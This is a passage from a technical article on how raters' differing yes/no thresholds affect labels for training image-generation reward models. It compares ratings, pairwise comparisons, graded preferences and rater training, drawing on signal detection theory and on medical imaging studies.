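This calibration reduced the average error in the labels from 1.17 points to 0.99. Huang and colleagues then trained one reward model on the raw scores and another on the calibrated ones, and tested both on pairs of edits to which people had given different scores. Calibration raised accuracy from 71.6% to 75.6%. Accuracy reached 77.2% with the full method, which also had the AI rescore doubtful cases, discarded those that remained doubtful, and gave more weight to reliable ties.

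Huang and colleagues trained on the sum of the four scores, so calibration can improve accuracy here, although PEBS couldn't. If the AI scores one quality too low and compresses its scores on another, correcting each scale can change which edit has the higher total. But accuracy on whether the edit matched a reference picture fell from 71.7% to 71.0% after calibration, which Huang and colleagues attribute to guesses that no calibration can repair.

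They also used the reward models to train image editors and asked 20 people to rate the results from 0 to 5. The editors scored 2.64 on average with rewards from raw labels, 2.89 with calibrated labels and 3.78 with the full method. Calibration alone accounted for less than a quarter of the improvement.

The human scores in this experiment served as an answer key. They set the level that labels alone can't determine, so whatever thresholds the scorers had became the standard for the other 280,000 pictures.

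## Do side-by-side comparisons solve the problem?

A rater who compares two pictures doesn't have to decide how good is good enough. Suppose the pictures have qualities s_A and s_B, and the rater's impressions of them are s_A + e_A and s_B + e_B, where e_A and e_B are perceptual noise. The rater picks A if

s_A + e_A > s_B + e_B

A strict rater would hold both pictures to a high threshold t and a lenient rater would hold both to a low one, but subtracting t from both sides leaves the inequality unchanged. If the noise in each impression is independent and has standard deviation σ, then

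P(A preferred to B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / (σ√2))

The √2 appears because both impressions are noisy. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed this kind of model in 1927, and Bradley–Terry is its counterpart with logistic noise. A Rasch analysis cancels the threshold in the same way, but only for pairs in which the same rater approved one picture and rejected the other. A comparison also orders pairs in which the rater would have approved both pictures or rejected both.

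### What signal detection theory predicts

In a forced-choice experiment, an observer sees one positive and one negative and must say which is which. With d′ = 1.5, the share of correct answers should be Φ(1.5/√2), or about 0.86, whatever the observer's threshold. With yes/no labels, the share was 0.77 for an unbiased rater and 0.68 for a very strict one.

Raters should also agree more often when they compare pictures side by side. The lenient and strict raters from the first section had a kappa of 0.22 on good/bad labels. They would reach about 0.51 when comparing pairs of one good and one bad picture. But two neutral raters, who have no threshold gap to remove, would also improve, from 0.30 to 0.51. Most of the improvement comes from seeing a second picture, so higher agreement on comparisons is weak evidence that thresholds caused the disagreement over labels.

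Predicting forced-choice results from yes/no data can give wrong answers if positives and negatives differ in spread. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* reports that d′ from yes/no answers averaged 1.85 across 11 data sets, compared with 1.36 and 1.43 for two measures that allow for unequal spread. The overestimate was larger for stricter observers. A d′ of 1.85 predicts 90% correct in forced choice, while the other two values predict 83–84%.

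### Six observers and fifty CT scans

Hoeijmakers, Martens and colleagues (2024), in *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable*, tested ratings and side-by-side comparisons on the same images. Five radiologists and a resident judged two sets of 50 abdominal CT scans, one with large differences in quality and one with small differences. The researchers had degraded some of the scans with artificial noise. Each observer rated every scan from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) and also ranked the scans in each set by repeatedly choosing the better of two.

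The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when observers give identical values. When quality varied a lot, the correlation for the average of all six observers was 0.67 with the scale and 0.79 with comparisons. When quality varied little, it was 0.28 with the scale and 0.56 with comparisons. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases. Individual observers still disagreed a great deal when they made comparisons. The implied correlation for a single observer rises only from 0.25 to 0.38 when quality varied a lot, and from 0.06 to 0.18 when it varied little.

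Some of this gain would occur even if comparisons provided no new information about the scans. An observer who scores every scan one point lower than the other observers do reduces this measure of agreement. Ranking removes that difference, because every complete ranking of 50 scans has the same average and spread. Subtracting each observer's average from their scale scores might therefore have achieved part of the improvement.

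The scale also lost information that no such correction could restore. More than 90% of the scans had a median score of 3 or 4. Observer 5 gave nearly every scan a 4, yet ranked the scans consistently on two occasions. Twenty-five scans appeared in both sets, which each observer judged at least two weeks apart. The table shows how well each observer's earlier and later judgments of those scans agreed.

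| Observer | Five-point scale | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Four observers were more consistent with comparisons than with the scale, one was about the same, and observer 4 was less consistent. Observer 4's decline could be chance, since the confidence intervals overlap, running from −0.08 to 0.66 for the scale and from 0 to 0.47 for comparisons. The sorting method may also have contributed. Comparing every pair would have taken 1,225 judgments, so the software used an algorithm that needs about 220. It assumes that if an observer prefers A to B and B to C, the observer also prefers A to C. One mistaken judgment can then move a scan past many others in the ranking without the observer seeing the pairs that would correct it.

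Ranking a set took about three times as long as rating it because ranking required more judgments, about 220 comparisons instead of 50 ratings. Each comparison must have taken about two thirds as long as a rating.

In a smaller study of brain scans, sorting didn't reduce agreement (Jang, Chang and colleagues, 2022, *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting*). Two technicians ranked 50 images by how badly the patient's movement had blurred them. When they compared all 1,225 pairs, their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.71. With sorting, they needed only 206 and 211 comparisons, and agreement was 0.77. One annotator spent 3.2 seconds on each sorted pair but only 1.2 seconds per pair when comparing all of them, so the longer task may have made people hurry.

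Both studies fit the earlier finding that retinal experts agreed more on how to order images than on how to label them. None of the three studies trained reward models on each kind of judgment to see which produced better scores.

### Ranking from yes and no

Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, calculate how much difficulty thresholds cause when there are no other sources of error. In their model, all raters perceive every item perfectly and agree on the order. They differ only in their thresholds, which nobody knows in advance. Scores and thresholds both lie between 0 and 1.

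For example, six pictures might have scores of 0.95 (A), 0.70 (B), 0.62 (C), 0.40 (D), 0.35 (E) and 0.10 (F). The first rater has a threshold of 0.50 and approves A, B and C. We then know that these three are better than the rest, but not how the pictures rank within either group. Each further rater can split one group in two.

| Rater's threshold | Groups so far, best first | Largest possible ranking error |
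|---|---|---|
| No raters yet | ABCDEF | 18 |
| 0.50 | ABC, DEF | 8 |
| 0.20 | ABC, DE, F | 6 |
| 0.80 | A, BC, DE, F | 4 |
| 0.55 | A, BC, DE, F | 4 |

The last column shows the total number of places the pictures move between the two most different orders that fit the labels. The fourth rater adds no information about the order, because no picture lies between 0.50 and 0.55. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the next rater has an 8% chance of separating B from C and a 5% chance of separating D from E. Separating both pairs would take about 25 more raters on average, or two side-by-side comparisons.

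If all the raters had a threshold of 0.50, the pictures would stay in two groups however many people labelled them. In this model, then, varied thresholds make a fine ranking possible.

For n items with random scores, the expected number of raters needed for a perfect ranking is infinite. Two items can be arbitrarily close together, and the wait for a threshold that falls between them grows without limit as the gap shrinks. Villemaud and colleagues therefore ask how many raters are needed for a nearly perfect ranking. If m raters have thresholds with the same distribution as the scores, and m is much larger than n, the expected error is about

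2n² / m

For n pictures, keeping the error small and constant takes on the order of n² raters. With 100 pictures, an error of 2 requires about 10,000 raters and at least as many labels. Sorting the pictures by comparison takes on the order of n log n judgments, or roughly 660 for 100 pictures if no one makes mistakes.

The error is larger when thresholds and scores have different distributions. The formula then gains a factor equal to the average of (f_X/f_Y)² over the raters' thresholds, where f_X is the density of scores and f_Y the density of thresholds. If thresholds cover the whole range evenly but all the pictures fall in the top half, the factor is 2, because half the raters approve everything. Finer scales reduce the error. A rater with a five-point scale has four thresholds, so a quarter as many raters can achieve the same accuracy.

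#### When raters are noisy

Real raters make errors, and this narrows the gap between the two methods. A borderline picture gets a yes on some occasions and a no on others, so yes-rates can order pictures even if everyone has the same threshold. Suppose two pictures are close in quality and near the average threshold, and every judgment comes from a different rater. In the signal detection model, ordering the pictures with equal confidence takes about

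2 × (1 + τ²/σ²)

times as many yes/no labels as comparisons, where τ is the spread of thresholds and σ the perceptual noise. The ratio is 2 if everyone shares a threshold and 4 if thresholds vary as much as perception does. A comparison requires looking at two pictures, so with a shared threshold the two methods need the same number of looks.

Training raters to share a threshold would therefore make it easier to order pictures near the threshold but harder to order pictures far from it. When pictures are three standard deviations of perceptual noise from a shared threshold, nearly every label is the same, and ordering them takes about 44 times as many labels as ordering pictures at the threshold. If raters' thresholds instead vary around that point as much as their perception does, the multiple falls to about 12.

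### What a comparison leaves out

If a rater compares two portraits that both have six-fingered hands, one of them still wins, so comparisons can't show where "good enough" begins. Hoeijmakers and colleagues acknowledge this for CT scans, where a hospital may need to know whether an image is good enough for a diagnosis.

The text study *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) raises the same objection to reward models trained on comparisons, which it says offer no trusted threshold for accepting a response. Its own reward model predicts a probability for each step on a rating scale, and training with labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" moves these probabilities into the matching part of the scale. Adding the labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on model size. But those benchmarks mainly test whether a model prefers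 the right response, not whether it accepts the right ones. The labels also bring back the thresholds that comparisons had removed, because they depend on someone's idea of "good".

#### Left or right

Comparisons have a bias of their own. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* distinguishes the criterion bias of yes/no tasks from the position bias of forced choice, in which people favour one of the two positions. Forced choice avoids the problem of thresholds only if observers have no such preference, as *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* points out. That condition often fails. In *Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity and Temporal Discrimination*, most participants who judged which of two durations was longer leaned towards one answer. (This was not a task about visual quality.)

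Suppose a rater is biased towards the left-hand picture by half a standard deviation of the difference between two impressions. With d′ = 1.5, the rater is right 94% of the time when the better picture is on the left and 71% when it is on the right. The average is 83%, slightly below the 86% an unbiased rater would achieve. If the software places pictures at random, the bias adds noise but favours neither picture. If it always puts the older generator's output on the left, that output will win 69% of comparisons between equally good pictures, and a Bradley–Terry model will learn a false reward gap of 0.8.

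#### Different values

Comparisons keep a rater's strictness from affecting the result, but they don't remove disagreements about what matters. In the earlier example, picture A was attractive but had a six-fingered hand, and picture B was plain. A got more yeses than B once the half of the raters who noticed the extra finger became very strict. With comparisons, B would win 56% of the time no matter how strict anyone was, because a strict rater's preference counts as much as anyone else's. But if 70% of the raters missed the extra finger, A would win 52% of the time. The result would be the same if those raters had noticed it and didn't mind.

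Even two people working on the same project can disagree often. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), a text study, both authors judged the same 204 pairs and agreed on 69.6% of them (kappa 0.39). These figures don't show how much of their disagreement came from different values and how much from close calls.

One response is to model the differences between raters. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) models consumers' rankings by giving each person their own weights for unobserved qualities of the items. People with similar rankings get similar weights, so the model can use one person's choices to help predict another's. Unlike a single Bradley–Terry score, this kind of model can represent a rater who cares more about hands than about style.

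### Ties and grades bring thresholds back

Many comparison tasks let raters say that two pictures are equally good. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* covers tasks with and without an "undecided" answer. Observers are supposed to guess when they are uncertain if that answer isn't available. Allowing it means each rater needs a new threshold for how large a difference has to be before they choose one picture over the other.

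Suppose A is better than B by one standard deviation of perceptual noise. One rater reports any perceived difference above 0.5 standard deviations, and another reports only those above 1.5.

| | Prefers A | Tie | Prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties not allowed | 76% | – | 24% |
| Reports differences above 0.5 | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| Reports differences above 1.5 | 36% | 60% | 4% |

If developers discard the ties, A wins 82% of the first rater's remaining comparisons and 90% of the second's. Both raters perceive the same gap, but a Bradley–Terry model would learn a reward gap of 1.5 from the first rater and 2.2 from the second. The order is still right, so this error is milder than the reversals that good/bad labels can cause.

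#### Learning the cut points

Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" add more thresholds. Developers of language models have often handled grades by choosing numbers by hand, for example by giving a strong preference three times the weight of a slight one. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, estimate the thresholds from the data instead. Grades run from −3 (B much better) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (A much better), and

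P(grade ≤ k) = σ(ζ_k − [r(A) − r(B)])

where σ is the logistic function and ζ_k is the cut point between grade k and the next grade up. Training adjusts the reward model and the cut points together. It also penalises large cut points, because otherwise a model that sorted every training pair correctly could keep lowering its loss by scaling up all the rewards and cut points.

On 448 held-out pairs of text responses, the jointly trained model predicted the exact grade for 29.7% and came within one grade for 72.5%. Fitting cut points to reward models that were already trained gave at most 16.1% exact and 48.7% within one grade. Joint training helped less consistently with choosing the better response. Afsharrad and colleagues tested 12 combinations of three base models, two training sets and two benchmarks, and the version they found most effective, with cut points symmetric around zero, had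 the highest average score in 7 of them.

The model uses one set of cut points for all raters. It can learn that raters in general rarely say "much better", but it can't distinguish a reserved rater from an effusive one. Separate cut points for each rater would be a natural extension, but they would require rater identities.

#### When grades make things worse

Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) show in *When Less Is More* that discarding the grades can give a better ranking. They compare two simple ways to score an item, adding up the grades it receives and counting only its wins and losses. With enough comparisons, counting wins and losses is more likely to recover the true order.

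Suppose the better of two pictures wins 60% of comparisons, and the winner's margin is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The margins then only add noise, so after 100 comparisons the worse picture comes out ahead about 3% of the time if we add up the margins, compared with about 2% if we count wins.

The grades are noise because the model assumes that the gap in quality affects who wins but not how high the grade is once the winner is known. If raters do say "much better" more often when the gap is large, grades contain useful information and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also covers only simple counting, not methods that learn what each grade means.

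Xu and colleagues found the same advantage in real ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. For each pair of films that a user had rated differently, they subtracted one rating from the other to get a graded comparison. Counting wins predicted held-out preferences more accurately than adding up these differences. This may be partly because a user who gives mostly 1s and 5s produces larger differences than one who gives mostly 3s and 4s, and so has more influence on the sum. Both users have the same influence when wins are counted instead.

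### Mixing ratings and comparisons

Ratings can supply the cut-off that comparisons lack. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score, θ₀, marks the boundary between favourable and unfavourable. The model learns θ₀ along with the scores of the real items, so ratings and comparisons share one scale. For yes/no labels, this amounts to the Rasch formula with the same severity for every rater.

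In simulations with a fixed budget, collecting both ratings and comparisons gave more accurate results than collecting either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the comparisons focused on those items. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a data set of compressed videos, also combines ratings with Bradley–Terry comparisons to give each video a single visual quality score.

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, October 2026) describes a method for finding the best few items in a large pool by choosing whether to ask for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating or a comparison next. After each answer, the method updates its estimate of every item and estimates how much each possible question would reduce the expected loss from wrongly including or excluding items. It then asks the question with the largest reduction relative to its cost. Near the end of the budget,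 it switches to questions that could immediately change the selection.

The method typically starts with ratings to find promising items, then uses comparisons between items near the cut-off. In the simulations, ratings were correct 75% of the time and comparisons 85%. The budget covered four ratings per item, and a comparison cost as much as two or three ratings. Goldberger and Rudi measured how far the selected items fell short of the true best ones in total quality. With ratings alone, the shortfall was 1.3 to 15.9 times that of the mixed method. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixed method when a comparison cost as much as two ratings. Raising that cost to three ratings increased the shortfall by 57–167% with comparisons alone and by 43–88% with the mixed method.

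A much simpler plan, which used the first half of the budget for ratings and the second half for comparisons, came close to the adaptive method in some cases. The adaptive method beat it in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%.

Both models assume that all raters share a threshold. Goldberger and Rudi tested this assumption by giving each simulated rater one of two thresholds. The shortfall changed by between −7% and +3%, which could be chance. But the thresholds varied only half as much as the raters' perceptual noise, and variation of that size compresses differences in quality by about 11%. Each judgment came from a different rater, with the two types equally likely, so neither type judged a particular kind of item more often. The test therefore omits the case where threshold differences do the most harm, in which strict and lenient raters see different pictures.

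## How should a rating task be designed?

Before anyone labels a picture, developers can measure each rater's threshold, bring the thresholds closer together, vary them on purpose, or make sure that strict and lenient raters see the same kinds of pictures. Experiments on images have tested most of these options, mainly with doctors and volunteers, but none of those described here involved training a reward model.

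### What a hundred known pictures can measure

The direct way to measure d′ and c is a calibration set, a group of items whose true status the team already knows. Suppose the set has 50 good and 50 bad pictures, and a rater approves 77% of the good ones and 23% of the bad ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.48 and a c of 0. When a rate p comes from n items, the variance of its z-value is approximately

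p(1 − p) / (n × φ(z)²)

where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. For both rates here, that is 0.177 / (50 × 0.304²), or about 0.038. d′ is the difference between the two z-values, so its variance is twice as large and its standard error is about 0.28. c is half their sum with the sign reversed, so its standard error is half as large, about 0.14.

The gap in c between two such raters has a standard error of √2 × 0.14, or about 0.20. A gap of 1, like that between the lenient and strict raters in the first section, is five times its standard error, so it is clear. A gap of 0.2 could easily be chance. Each rater would have to label about 190 good and 190 bad pictures for that gap to reach twice its standard error. A calibration set of ordinary size is enough to identify raters whose thresholds are far from the others', but not to rank the rest.

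An even split between good and bad pictures gives the most precise estimates. Going from 50 good and 50 bad pictures to 10 good and 90 bad raises the standard error of c from 0.14 to 0.23. But the split can also move the threshold. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists were more lenient in a laboratory session where half the cases showed cancer than in the clinic. To measure the threshold raters use in their everyday work, a team should hide the known pictures among the ordinary ones, a few at a time, although a precise estimate will then take longer.

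Some judgments also have no known correct answer. A team can count the dogs in a picture, but for visual appeal the correct answer is just the opinion of whoever chose the calibration set. A rater's c then measures strictness relative to those people, and if those people are strict, a typical rater will look lenient.

### Confidence answers

Asking raters how sure they are takes little extra effort and gives several points on the ROC curve instead of one. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023) shows why that matters. In the study, 15 people without medical training looked at 200 mammograms for half a second each and rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that the breast was abnormal. They then did nine training sessions, with feedback after each answer on whether it was right, and repeated the test immediately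 afterwards and about a week later.

Raat and colleagues counted ratings above 50 as "abnormal" to calculate d′ and c, then varied the cutoff from 1 to 99 to plot the full ROC curve.

| | Before training | After training | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| c | −0.04 | −0.36 | −0.28 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.582 | 0.589 | 0.568 |

Judged by yes/no answers alone, training would appear to have raised d′ by more than a third. If the two evidence curves had equal spread, that increase would have raised the area under the curve by nearly 0.03, but the area rose by only 0.007. Across all 15 people, only the change in c was statistically significant, and the lasting effect was mostly a more lenient threshold. Nine participants who had improved during the training sessions did show a significant gain in d′, but it faded within a week.

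Raat and colleagues suggest that the participants took missed cancers more seriously than false alarms. Another possible explanation is that 60% of the training mammograms were abnormal, which favours calling a mammogram abnormal.

Confidence answers also let a team postpone its choice of standard. If it later decides that "good" should mean a confidence of at least 70, it can relabel the old data without asking the raters again. But raters differ in how they use a confidence scale, so the same number from two raters may reflect different standards.

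### Who sees which pictures

The most harmful pattern, in which strict and lenient raters grade different images, is also the easiest to prevent. *Data quality biases normative models derived from fetal brain MRI*, a study of scans from several hospitals, shows how it can arise even in careful work. Three raters first graded the same 25 images for quality. Their intraclass correlation was 0.75, using a version of the measure that counts a constant gap between raters as disagreement. After discussing the cases they disagreed on, they divided the full collection of 635 scans by data set. One rater graded two data sets, and the other two raters graded one each.

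If one of the three raters remained stricter after the discussion, that rater's hospital will appear to produce worse scans, and it will be impossible to determine from the final grades whether the rater or the scans caused the difference. The researchers relied on an earlier test of the same protocol, in which agreement after training had reached 0.89. Randomly assigning scans from all the hospitals to the raters would have removed the problem without extra ratings.

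Random assignment protects the ranking of the pictures, but measuring thresholds precisely requires pictures that raters share. Suppose the lenient and strict raters from the first section both label the same 50 pictures. If they err independently, the lenient rater will approve about 18 that the strict rater rejects, and the strict rater will approve about 3 that the lenient rater rejects. That difference is enough to establish who is stricter, even if nobody knows which pictures are good. If each rater labels 1,000 pictures, the shared set is 5% of the work.

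It is essential to record who gave each label. The time of the label, its place in the session and the exact wording of the question are also worth recording, because thresholds can change with all of them. Each rater should see the pictures in a different random order. *Serial Dependence in Dermatological Judgments* found that people's judgments of skin lesions were influenced by the images they had just seen, and that feedback didn't eliminate the effect. If everyone sees the same order, this effect can raise or lower the ratings of the same pictures each time.

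Teams can also control prevalence, the share of bad pictures in the set. If a new version of an image generator makes only 10 bad pictures in every 100, adding 80 known bad ones from older versions restores the share to 50%. Adding only 29 would keep it at 30%. The added pictures can also serve as calibration items. What teams tell raters also matters. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* cites an earlier experiment in which both experts and novices became stricter after researchers told them that cancerous cells would be rare.

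### Training with feedback

Training can raise or lower a rater's threshold, depending on which mistakes the material shows the rater. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, Trieu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) gave 25 Vietnamese radiologists 60 mammograms that focused on a type of cancer they often missed. The radiologists then saw which cases they had got wrong and read a second set of 60.

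The radiologists' hit rate was 11.4% higher in the second set, but the share of healthy women they correctly cleared was 18.5% lower, and the area under the ROC curve fell by 5.4%. This seems to be largely because they became more willing to report cancer. They also marked the location of cancers more accurately, so they may have learned something about what to look for. However, the second set was harder and contained other types of cancer, so the training may not have caused either change.

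In *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?*, Chen, James and colleagues (2023) describe training with the opposite emphasis. British readers of screening mammograms regularly take a test called PERFORMS, and in 2021 its organisers added an optional set of cases to teach them which features do not need a recall. Among 317 readers who took the optional set, false alarms fell from 16.7% in the round before to 12.0% in the round after, and recalls fell from 37.1% to 34.5%.

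Chen and colleagues don't report the hit rate, but it must have risen if both rounds had the same share of cancers and readers originally caught more than about 62% of them. Otherwise, the drop in false alarms would have lowered recalls by more than 2.6 points. That would mean the readers also discriminated better, because a stricter threshold alone would have lowered both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The two rounds used different cases, though, and the second set may simply have been easier.

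A control group makes such results easier to interpret. In *Diagnostics and Training of Affordance Perception in Healthy Young Adults*, people judged whether objects were within reach. After feedback, the trained group made fewer false alarms without losing hits, so d′ increased. Their average c moved closer to neutral, from −0.42 to −0.09, though this shift was only a trend. The control group's c barely changed, from −0.62 to −0.61.

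Feedback can leave raters with the wrong threshold for their next task. In the blast-cell study, some novices began with a feedback block in which cancerous cells became rare partway through. In the next block, half the cells were cancerous again and feedback had stopped, but these novices' c averaged 0.89. Novices who started without feedback had a c of 0.04 at the same prevalence. At the novices' d′ of about 0.7, a person would catch 62% of cancerous cells with the lower threshold and 29% with the higher one. The group with the higher threshold showed no sign of readjusting over the block's 120 images. A team that trains its raters should therefore use the same mix of good and bad pictures in training that the raters will see afterwards.

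Lasting improvements in cancer detection can also come from a lenient threshold. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers around the year they first took test sets. Readers whose detection rates increased most tended to have higher hit rates on the tests (correlation 0.69) and to clear fewer healthy women (−0.53).

### Written rules and reference pictures

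Raters may not need an instructor to become more consistent. *Improving membranous urethral length measurements on prostate MRI* compared written instructions, self-study with example cases, and expert teaching for raters measuring a short section of the urethra. Agreement rose from 0.56 to 0.80 with written instructions, from 0.54 to 0.76 with self-study, and from 0.52 to 0.74 with expert teaching. The typical difference from the expert reference fell by about a third in each group. Raters don't apply a yes/no threshold when measuring length, but they still have to decide where the structure begins and ends, and written instructions were apparently enough to guide that decision.

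Training improves some other judgments less. *Comparison of Immune Response Assessment in Colon Cancer by Immunoscore* compared pathologists' visual ratings of the immune response in tumour samples with the categories assigned by an automated system. After training, the pathologists newly agreed with the system on 20% of cases but stopped agreeing on 15%, a net gain of only 5 percentage points.

Raters can compare an image with reference pictures instead of applying a boundary described in words. Doctors who grade retinopathy of prematurity use three verbal categories (no plus, pre-plus and plus disease), and *SmartPlus* attributes part of their disagreement to a lack of standardized thresholds. In *P Score*, Binenbaum, Stahl and colleagues (2024) chose nine photographs showing progressively wider and more twisted vessels. Thirty ophthalmologists graded 150 images twice, a week apart, once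 with the three categories and once by choosing the closest photograph. The intraclass correlation was 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.62–0.72) with the categories and 0.75 (0.71–0.79) with the photographs.

This gain may come from the number of steps rather than the photographs, because a nine-step scale preserves more information than a three-step one. If two graders have identical thresholds, use every category equally often, and form impressions that correlate at 0.78, their grades will correlate at about 0.67 with three categories and 0.75 with nine. Comparing the nine photographs with nine worded steps would show whether the photographs help.

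Whether or not the photographs improve agreement, they also spare graders from deciding where disease begins, because a grader only has to pick the closest picture. Images that most graders called pre-plus averaged a score of 4.8, and those they called plus averaged 7.4, so a hospital could set a boundary near 6 and apply it to everyone's scores. Binenbaum and colleagues do not yet recommend this for treatment decisions. Developers of image generators could similarly ask raters to match each generated hand to a row of pictures ranging from flawless to badly deformed, then choose the cut-off themselves.

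### A severity score on the screen

A rating task can show raters a measurement of each image instead of examples to compare it with. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Generated Vascular Severity Score Improved Plus Disease Diagnosis* (Coyner, Young and colleagues, 2024) tested this with eleven experts in retinopathy of prematurity, nine of whom had practised for at least ten years. The experts graded 150 eye examinations from 110 infants, diagnosing each as no plus, pre-plus or plus disease and estimating the severity of the vessel changes from 1 to 9. A month later they graded the same examinations again, this time with a severity score from an AI system. An earlier study, *Artificial Intelligence for Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2022), had checked a similar AI score against the labels of 34 experts.

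Coyner and colleagues compared the readers' answers with a reference diagnosis. The reference combined the diagnosis from the original eye examination with labels from three experts who worked independently of the readers. The average weighted kappa between the readers' diagnoses and the reference rose from 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.59–0.75) to 0.81 (0.71–0.86). The area under the ROC curve, calculated from the 1–9 severity estimates, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, a difference of 0.04 (0.01–0.06).

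Unlike the area under the curve, kappa depends on where each expert sets the threshold. Assuming normal distributions with equal variance, areas of 0.94 and 0.98 correspond to d′ values of 2.2 and 2.9. So the score helped the experts order the eyes as the reference did, not only align their thresholds.

Better ordering might account for the whole rise in kappa. In a simplified yes/no task with equal numbers of diseased and healthy eyes, if a neutral rater's d′ rose from 2.2 to 2.9, their kappa against the truth would rise from about 0.73 to 0.85, the same increase of 0.12. The experts' thresholds may also have moved closer together, but the published averages don't include c.

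Every expert in the study graded the examinations first without the score and then with it, and no comparison group graded twice without it. Practice or memory could therefore explain some of the improvement, though the experts probably remembered few of the 150 examinations after a month.

A shared score can also lead raters to make the same errors. If the AI system overrates eyes photographed in poor light, all eleven experts may overrate them too, and they will agree more with one another. If eleven readers are each right 85% of the time and err independently, their majority vote will be right 99.7% of the time. If they all defer to a score that is right 95% of the time, each reader improves, but the accuracy of the majority vote falls to 95%. Real readers share some errors anyway, so the loss would be smaller in practice. A rise in agreement with the reference could also be misleading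 if the score's developers had tuned it to the same kind of diagnoses, because the experts would then share the reference's mistakes.

A team could measure how much raters depend on a displayed score by showing deliberately wrong scores on a few images and counting how often raters follow them. It could also record each rater's own answer before revealing the score.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, ask people only for comparisons, which produce a ranking, and take the scores from a predictive model. When the scores of two adjacent items contradict the ranking, the method replaces both with their average. If people rank A below B but the model gives A 0.6 and B 0.5, both get 0.55. Raters' thresholds don't affect the result, but if the model's scores are too high or too low overall, the method doesn't correct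 them.

### Limiting the number of yeses

The bluntest way to align thresholds is to give raters a quota. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* (Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2019), five experienced radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least two months apart. Twenty of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists could recall as many cases as they liked the first time, 30 the second time and 20 the third. The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from the published hit and false-alarm rates.

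| | No limit | 30 recalls | 20 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average d′ | 1.83 | 1.82 | 1.67 |
| Average c | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Range of c | −0.35 to 0.25 | 0.44 to 0.51 | 0.71 to 0.80 |
| Median area under the ROC curve | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Because the quota fixed the number of recalls, it was almost certain to bring the thresholds closer together. Average d′ hardly changed with a quota of 30 recalls. It was lower with a quota of 20, but the drop came mostly from one radiologist, and each d′ has a standard error of about 0.3 because there were only 20 cancers.

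Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues conclude that the lower quota reduced the radiologists' performance, citing lower hit rates and a smaller area under the curve. A stricter threshold explains the lower hit rates. The area probably fell because the radiologists gave confidence scores only to cases they recalled, so the curve has no points beyond the last recalled case and must continue in a straight line to the top-right corner. With the typical hit rate of 55% and false-alarm rate of 5% at 20 recalls, a single point joined to the bottom-left and top-right corners gives an area of 0.75.

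Quotas have a more serious weakness outside the laboratory, where raters see different cases. A rater with a d′ of 1.5 who must approve 35% of each batch needs a c of 0.5 if half the pictures are good, but a c of 0 if only 23% are, so the quota itself creates differences in threshold. Even with identical batches, forcing equal rates on raters of unequal skill can do harm, as the pneumonia study suggested.

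### Two questions instead of one

Teams can also vary thresholds on purpose. *Two is better than one* (Shan, Sun and Wang, 2026), a theoretical paper, examines how strict a platform's yes/no questions should be. For example, "Is this picture acceptable?" will get more yeses than "Is this one of the best pictures you have seen?" The paper describes each question by a curve β(θ), the probability that an item gets a yes, where θ is the item's quality rank from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

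Their first result is that any question whose answers are partly random can be improved by splitting it in two. Half the raters get a more lenient question and half a stricter one, with the curves

β⁺ = min(2β, 1) and β⁻ = max(2β − 1, 0)

The average of the two equals β, so the expected number of yeses for each item stays the same, but the count varies less. Suppose 40 raters judge two pictures, and the original question gets 30% yeses for one and 40% for the other. The expected counts are 12 and 16, and the difference between the counts has a standard deviation of 4.2. After the split, 20 raters answer the lenient question and say yes 60% and 80% of the time, while the other 20 answer the strict one and always say no. The expected counts are still 12 and 16, but the standard deviation of the difference falls to 2.8, so the better picture is more likely to get more yeses.

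If every rater can get a different question, the best design uses sharp thresholds at equal intervals. Four raters would get thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which sort the items into five groups. Shan and colleagues measure accuracy as the probability of ranking a random pair correctly minus the probability of ranking it wrongly, so ties count as zero. With k raters, the highest possible accuracy is 1 − 1/(k + 1), which is 0.91 for ten raters. The best single question they found reaches about 0.79, and provably no single question can exceed 0.85.

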